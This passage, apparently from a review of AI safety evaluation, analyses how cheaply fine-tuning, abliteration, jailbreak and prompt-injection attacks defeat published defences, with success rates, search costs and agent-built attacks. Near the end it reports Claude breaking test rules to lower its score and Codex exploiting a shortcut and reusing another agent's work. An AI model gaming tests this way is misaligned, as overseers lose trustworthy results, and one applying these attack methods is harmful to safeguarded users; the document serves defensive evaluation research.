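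A failed run can be weak evidence that a model resists attack. In the LoRA rows, the attack succeeded about 1% of the time against both models at the default learning rate, and an evaluator could have concluded that neither needed further testing. Changing only the learning rate raised success above 60% on both.

PATCHER's lead over the other defences stayed about the same when the attack took more steps on the same data, but the protection weakened as the number of different examples grew. *A Few Steps Further* varied only the length of training, so its cost curves may understate what an attacker who also had more data could do. The 21 changes in PATCHER's test mostly altered one setting at a time, so they provide little evidence about combinations. On the larger Llama 3 8B, even the default attack succeeded 46% of the time.

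### How many trials a search takes

If one configuration isn't enough, the attacker can try others. Suppose that a share p of the available configurations succeeds and the attacker picks them at random. The chance of at least one success in N trials is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If one configuration in ten succeeds, 22 trials have a 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, chance of including at least one success. Murphy and colleagues reported that a job averaged $50 through a company's fine-tuning service, or 15 minutes on H100 GPUs for an open-weight model. The table uses these averages to estimate the money or GPU time the search would take.

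| Share of configurations that succeed | Trials for a 90% chance | Cost through a service | Time on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4 | $200 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 5 | 11 | $550 | 2.75 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 22 | $1,100 | 5.5 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | $2,250 | 11.25 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | $11,500 | 57.5 hours |

These budgets give a 90% chance of success, but most attackers would need fewer trials because they can stop at the first success. If one configuration in ten succeeds, the first success takes ten trials on average. A search program that learns from earlier trials should do better than random picking, and AI agents can run the trials. A defence that defeats 90% of configurations may therefore add only an afternoon of computing to the attack.

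Three of PATCHER's 21 changed attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. If the same share held across everything an attacker might try, 15 random tries would have a 90% chance of including one. The developers' list isn't a random sample, so this estimate is rough.

The formula can also provide evidence for a defence. If N randomly chosen configurations all fail, the evaluator can say with 90% confidence that the share that works is at most 1 − 0.1^(1/N). After 22 failures, that limit is 10%. After one failure it is 90%, so nearly every other configuration could still work. These limits apply only to the settings in the search, not to a different method.

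### Recognising a success

The arithmetic assumes that attackers know when an attack has worked. They can easily see that a model no longer refuses, but judging whether its answers are correct may take the expertise they hoped to get from it.

Suppose one configuration in ten produces a useful model and two in ten produce a model that complies but writes nonsense. An attacker who can't tell them apart and stops at the first apparent success will have a useful model only a third of the time. An attacker who overlooks half the real successes needs 45 trials for a 90% chance of finding one, compared with 22 for an attacker who recognises them all. Poor judgement makes the search longer, but it is weak protection because attackers can run public tests of ordinary ability and use another model to grade the answers.

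### Attacks that need no training

These costs matter only if the attacker has to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two attacks that require no training, abliteration and prefill. They tried both attacks against TAR and against SEAM, a safeguard that makes harmful training damage the model's general abilities. The table shows how well abliteration worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

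| Requests | Model | No attack (%) | Abliteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | undefended | 13 | 85 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | undefended | 5 | 97 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 96 |
| | TAR | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | undefended | 7 | 97 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 93 |
| | TAR | 29 | 33 |

The conference abstract, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, reports that harmful answers from defended models rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. In the full results, however, the highest figure for a defended model is 96%, and TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack. SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration on two of the three sets. TAR offered a good deal more, but how much is unclear because the paper gives a second figure for TAR on HarmBench, 77%, apparently for the same search.

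The attack is simple, but it is tuned. Kuo and colleagues tried every layer of the model at three strengths, 96 configurations in all, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. Against SEAM on BeaverTails, trying one random configuration succeeded on 4% of requests, trying 20 succeeded on 39%, and trying all 96 succeeded on 73%. The search formula would predict 56% for 20 trials, which is too high because requests differ in difficulty. Several configurations work on the easy requests, and few or none work on the hard ones.

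Against SEAM, an attacker who could recognise success no longer needed most of that search. When Kuo and colleagues first compared the configurations on separate requests, the best one alone succeeded on 58% of the BeaverTails requests, and the best five on 69%. Against TAR, the best one succeeded on only 6% and the best 20 on 21%, so the attacker still had to try many configurations and still failed on most requests.

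Abliteration did little damage to general knowledge. With one configuration applied to every question, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5% and the TAR model's rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The TAR model's answers to ordinary instructions got worse, however.

A separate test on BeaverTails, with a different judge, compared fine-tuning with abliteration. TAR cut the success rate of a fine-tuning attack from 76.6% to 50.4%, but abliteration still succeeded 83.0% of the time. The fine-tuning attack used a single configuration, so this doesn't establish that abliteration is stronger in general. But the barrier to attackers depends only on the successful attack that takes the least effort, and an attacker who can use abliteration has no reason to do the training that TAR makes harder.

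*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three other open-weight models, one of which has a self-destructive safeguard. It recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release. Developers can also train against abliteration, which takes less compute than fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues added simulated abliteration to TAR's training, which lowered abliteration's success rate from 83.0% to 67.0% and fine-tuning's from 50.4% to 43.0%.

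## Language-model defences attacked by people and by AI agents who tune

Fine-tuning and abliteration change the model itself. An attacker who can't do that has to attack through the text the model reads, either with a jailbreak or with a prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads for a user. Developers have published many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and most did very well in their first tests.

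Those tests were often weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reported that the text attacks of the time often failed to find harmful inputs even when researchers knew they existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues criticised developers for still mostly testing defences with fixed lists of old prompts, or with generic attacks such as GCG run with little compute. They retested 12 defences with stronger attacks, and most failed more than 90% of the time.

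### Twelve defences retested

All the attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score them on the defended model, select the best and use the results to propose better ones. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model proposes the prompts and learns from their scores. In the search version, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts and a language model suggests changes to them. Nasr and colleagues also used a gradient attack, a type they consider still unreliable on text, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

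| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text | search | over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | search | over 95 |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on examples of attacks | reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | trains the model on examples of attacks | reinforcement learning | 100 |
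| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | search | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detect suspicious text | search | over 90 |
| PIGuard | detects suspicious text | search | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text distracts a second model from a secret task | reinforcement learning | over 80 |
| MELON | repeats the run without the user's request and looks for the same actions | search | 76 to 95 |

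The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do, which was about as high as with no defence.

The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, they reported 2% on a benchmark of fixed attacks, but the search reached 96% in the same setting. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of that benchmark's fixed attacks. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, including some optimised with GCG. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so false alarms by an automatic judge can't explain the new figures. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the rates come from different tests and don't show which defence is best.

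On a selected group of cases, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human figure describes the best of a large group, not a typical attacker.

### How much of this was tuning

The retests differed from the original tests in several ways at once. A fixed list of prompts isn't optimised for any target, whereas the new attacks searched for prompts that worked on the defended model itself. They also used far more computing power, and the researchers chose an attack to suit each defence. Against detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Little of this is hyperparameter tuning, so the rise from 2% to 96% reflects much more than tuning. New attack ideas played a small part, since Nasr and colleagues say that existing ones were enough when applied carefully.

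The results for MELON isolate the effect of having information about the defence. The search already succeeded 76% of the time without any, and it succeeded 95% of the time when the language model that suggested changes had full information about how MELON works.

More attempts can also raise the success rate a great deal. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that adaptive attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The real figure is lower, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, as Kuo and colleagues found with abliteration.

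An attack such as PAIR, which is supposed to improve its prompts, may succeed largely because every step gives it another try. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compared the prompts from each stage of several attacks with the first prompt, and found that most of the attacks did not produce better prompts as they went on. An evaluator who sees success rise with the number of steps could easily mistake the effect of repeated attempts for good optimisation.

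Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it in 24 hours with a cluster of GPUs. That is a reasonable standard for a security claim, but the results give only a loose upper bound on how hard the defences are to break.

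### Published settings, automated search and an AI agent

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, measured the effect of settings more directly. They gave AI coding agents a library of 33 published attacks and a test program with a fixed compute budget, and asked them to develop better attacks. Each agent repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new version and ran it.

The main test used an artificial task in which the attack has to find a short string that makes a model output a particular sequence of random tokens. The score is a loss, and a lower loss is better for the attacker. Raising e to minus the loss gives the typical probability that the model assigns to each of those tokens, so a loss of 3.43 corresponds to about 3%, and a loss of 1.85 to about 16%.

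Panfilov and colleagues compared three approaches. First, they ran the published attacks with their published settings. Second, they tuned 25 of those attacks for 100 trials each with Optuna, the search program used in TamperBench, and tested the best 12 on new targets. Third, they had Claude Code write 124 versions of its own. The table shows some of the losses on the new targets, and the average also includes two Gemma models. Claude Code did not use Llama-3-8B during development.

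| Attack | Settings | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | published | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| | automated search | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG (an improved GCG) | published | 4.04 | 3.69 | 2.44 | 3.43 |
| | automated search | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| I-GCG with gradient scaling | published | 4.05 | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
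| | automated search | 2.47 | 3.35 | 2.61 | 2.97 |
| ADC | published | 8.62 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| | automated search | 5.24 | 10.89 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Agent's version 53 | agent | 0.72 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | agent | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The lowest average for any published attack fell from 3.23 to 2.51 after the automated search, and the agent's best versions reached 1.85. Changing settings alone produced slightly more than half of the total improvement. However, Panfilov and colleagues put the published attacks at a disadvantage by removing the parts designed specifically for jailbreaking, such as terms that discourage refusals. They warn that a low rank on this task doesn't mean an attack is weak at its original purpose.

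The automated search also overfitted its training targets. On Qwen, it lowered the loss of I-GCG with gradient scaling from 3.78 to 1.70 on the targets it trained on and from 4.02 to 2.45 on new ones, a gain about a quarter smaller. The tuned settings transferred even less well to other models. The search improved ADC on Qwen but made it worse on all four other models. Three of the 12 tuned attacks had a higher average loss than with their published settings. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one model and reuses the settings on another can therefore make it weaker than the default.

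The agent made ADC much stronger. ADC starts with a blend of many tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to one. The agent's most successful versions combined ADC with the gradient scaling from I-GCG, and most of the versions it wrote changed only settings. The third approach therefore mixes redesign and tuning, and separating the two would require an automated search on the combined attack. The agent was efficient, writing 124 versions, only a few more than the number of trials the automated search ran on each single attack.

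### A fixed attack that carried over

The best evidence that a fixed attack can be strong comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who then took attacks that agents had developed on the random-token task and ran them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3 trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In each of the 50 tests, a document contained an injection, and the attack succeeded if the model printed one particular word instead of doing what the user had asked.

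The best attacks from Claude and another agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded in all 50 tests. The best published attack, after automated tuning, succeeded in 41 (82%). That difference is too large to be chance. On a smaller, 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model, Kimi's attack reached 92% and Claude's 84%, a difference of four tests that could easily be noise. Panfilov and colleagues ran the larger model in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have made it easier to attack, but the published attacks had the same advantage.

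The agents had tuned their attacks on other models and another task, not on SecAlign or prompt injection, so the attacks count as untuned under the definition used here. They still optimise a new string for every test, but the procedure and its settings stay the same. A default is weak if its values are poor or don't suit the target, and a fixed configuration can avoid both problems if somebody has already searched well for it.

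On Llama-2-7B, both versions of the agent's attack in the table did slightly worse than ordinary GCG with its published settings, and clearly worse than GCG with settings found by the automated search. An evaluator who used the agent's attack as the standard for every model would have made Llama 2 look safer than it is. Choosing the best tested attack for each of the five models gives an average loss of 1.26, compared with 1.85 for the best single attack. Some of that difference is due to the winner's curse.

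### Why the success rates changed between versions

The first version of *Claudini* appeared in March 2026 and the latest in November. The second target in the table is GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether a request breaks a policy. The attack tries to make the model approve requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Target | Attack | First version (%) | Latest version (%) |
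|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | best from an agent | 100 | 100 |
| | best existing | 56 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | best from an agent | 40 | 80 |
| | best existing | 10 or less | under 50 |

On SecAlign, the agents' lead over existing attacks fell from 44 points in the first version to 18 in a later one, entirely because the existing attacks did better. Panfilov and colleagues had first used only Claude Code and later added other agents, but that can't have improved the existing attacks. Either they found better settings for those attacks or they changed the test. In both cases, the earlier comparison exaggerated what the agent had added.

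Most of the rise from 40% to 80% on the safeguard seems to come from a change in the test. A second run against this model produced a new attack, but the latest version of *Claudini* also gives a higher success rate for the best attack from the first run. The main results put it at 75%, while the appendix still has the old figure of 40%. On that evidence, 35 of the 40 extra points come from how Panfilov and colleagues measured success, and the best attack in the latest version is only about five points ahead of the old one. The higher figures were already in the paper's second version, so they don't reflect anything agents learned to do between the summer and November.

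The safeguard comparison also includes no automatically tuned attacks. Tuning greatly improved the existing attacks on the random-token task, so the lack of it could account for some of the agents' lead of more than 30 points here. Panfilov and colleagues themselves warn that comparing a new attack with untuned defaults can overstate how much it contributes.

### A standard attack for language models

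Language-model researchers have no standard test as widely accepted as AutoAttack is among image researchers. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) propose Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) as a candidate in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*.

IHO trains one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes several prompts for each harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge scores how harmful the answers are. Training then makes prompts like the successful ones more likely and prompts like the failures less likely, and the cycle repeats. The attack uses only the target's answers, so it also works on commercial models and on systems that protect the model with a separate detector.

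Limbach and colleagues distinguish an "adaptive" attack, which a person designs for a particular defence, from an "adapting" one, which uses the target's responses to adjust itself. IHO is an adapting attack. It uses the same method on every target but trains a separate attacker for each, which can then handle new requests without more training. AutoAttack similarly keeps its procedure fixed but adjusts its step size to the target.

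They trained on 60 harmful requests and kept 40 others for testing. Almost every attack in the comparison got the same budget of 512 answers per request. PAIR appears twice, once with its low default budget and once with the full 512, so readers can see how much of its weakness comes from the default. To compare attacks at a smaller number of attempts n, they calculate the expected success rate as

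1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where m is the number of attempts they recorded, k is how many of those succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of 512 attempts worked, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Many comparisons of attacks would be fairer with this simple correction.

IHO was the strongest attack on most of the models, for both the training requests and new ones. It also did considerably better than earlier attacks on GLM-5.3-flash, a model served through an API with an undisclosed detector. IHO trains on scores from StrongREJECT's judge, which also supplies the main results, so it could learn to score well without producing real harm. Limbach and colleagues checked the results with a second judge and with people. Human grading showed that automatic judges can overstate success by up to 213%, which would turn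 a true rate of 10% into a reported 31%. IHO still did considerably better than its strongest rival when people graded the answers.

A good standard attack would make it much harder for developers to report near-zero success rates based on old prompts. Developers could also train against it, with the same risk of overfitting as in TAR. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any automated attack as the target a defence should beat. IHO is a sensible first test, but a defence that passes it needs further tests with attacks its developers haven't seen.

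Evaluators also have to decide whether a standard attack may vary its wording from model to model. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compare two attackers who hide an injection in the output of a tool that an AI agent uses. One must use the same template on every model, while the other knows which model will read the injection and picks a template for it. Both choose their templates on one set of runs and are tested on another. The attacker who knew the model lowered GPT-5.4's rate of recognising the injection by 19.6 percentage points. No other model's rate moved, and only GPT-5.4's had room to fall. Lower recognition doesn't necessarily mean more harm. When Bhatti and Vaddina simulated a system that hands flagged cases to a backup model, the same attack raised or lowered the estimated harm depending on the backup.

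### Agent-run tuning as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues propose that evaluators go beyond a standard attack and treat attacks developed by AI agents as "the minimum adversarial pressure any new defense is expected to withstand". Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but agents can now do enough of the work to make the proposal practical. Attackers can use the same agents, so it is becoming less realistic to assume that they will keep the default settings.

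The direct cost is moderate. Panfilov and colleagues used standard subscriptions, at $200 for Claude Code, $100 for Codex and $20 for the service that ran Kimi, and gave each agent five A100 GPUs. Their budget of 10¹⁷ operations per run takes about a quarter of an hour on one A100 at a third of its peak speed. At that rate, an agent testing 124 versions on ten targets each would need just under three days on five GPUs. A well-funded company could easily afford this, but it is a real expense for a small university group with several defences to test.

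Reproducibility is a bigger problem, because the result depends heavily on which agent does the work. These are the losses of each agent's best legitimate attack on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Source of the attack | Training targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best published attack after automated search | 1.70 | 2.45 |

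GLM's attack was worse than the one from the automated search, and GPT-5.5's small lead on new targets is well within the variation between targets. A defence could pass the proposed test with one of these agents and fail it with another. Claude and Kimi independently arrived at the same combination of ADC and gradient scaling, which suggests that strong agents may often find similar attacks. But two runs of an agent against the safeguard model produced different algorithms, and companies regularly replace the models these agents run on.

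Somebody also has to supervise the agent. After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, Claude began breaking the rules of the test to improve its score. It used longer strings than the budget allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started each run from the best string of the previous one. The training loss fell to 0.028, but the attacks did not work on new targets. Another agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found within eight attempts that it could copy the target text into the starting input. That shortcut had the lowest loss of any version on new targets, 0.04, but did worse on SecAlign than the best tuned published attack. Testing on new targets exposed Claude's tricks but not this shortcut, so it is also worth reading the agent's code and trying the attack on a different task. In a separate run, Codex tried to build on the solutions of a Claude agent that was using the same GPUs,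 and Panfilov and colleagues had to stop the run and roll it back.

Publishing the finished attack makes an evaluation partly reproducible. An agent's search may be impossible to repeat exactly, but the attack it produces is ordinary code with fixed settings, so other groups can run it on the same defence. Evaluators should also report which agent they used, how many versions of the attack it wrote and what budget each version had. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a defence that "survived an agent-run attack" faced a weak agent for an afternoon or a strong one for weeks.

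The proposal has limits even when the agent does well. The attacks in *Claudini* need the model's gradients, so outside researchers can't run them on a closed model. If a defence survives, we know only that one agent failed to break it within one budget. People may still break it, as they did in the cases where the search by Nasr and colleagues failed.

It makes sense to run a cheap standard attack on every defence first, then use an agent only on those it fails to break. FAR.AI tested four commercial models under identical conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, and an agent would have added little there. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, so a longer search by an agent would be worth paying for on those two.
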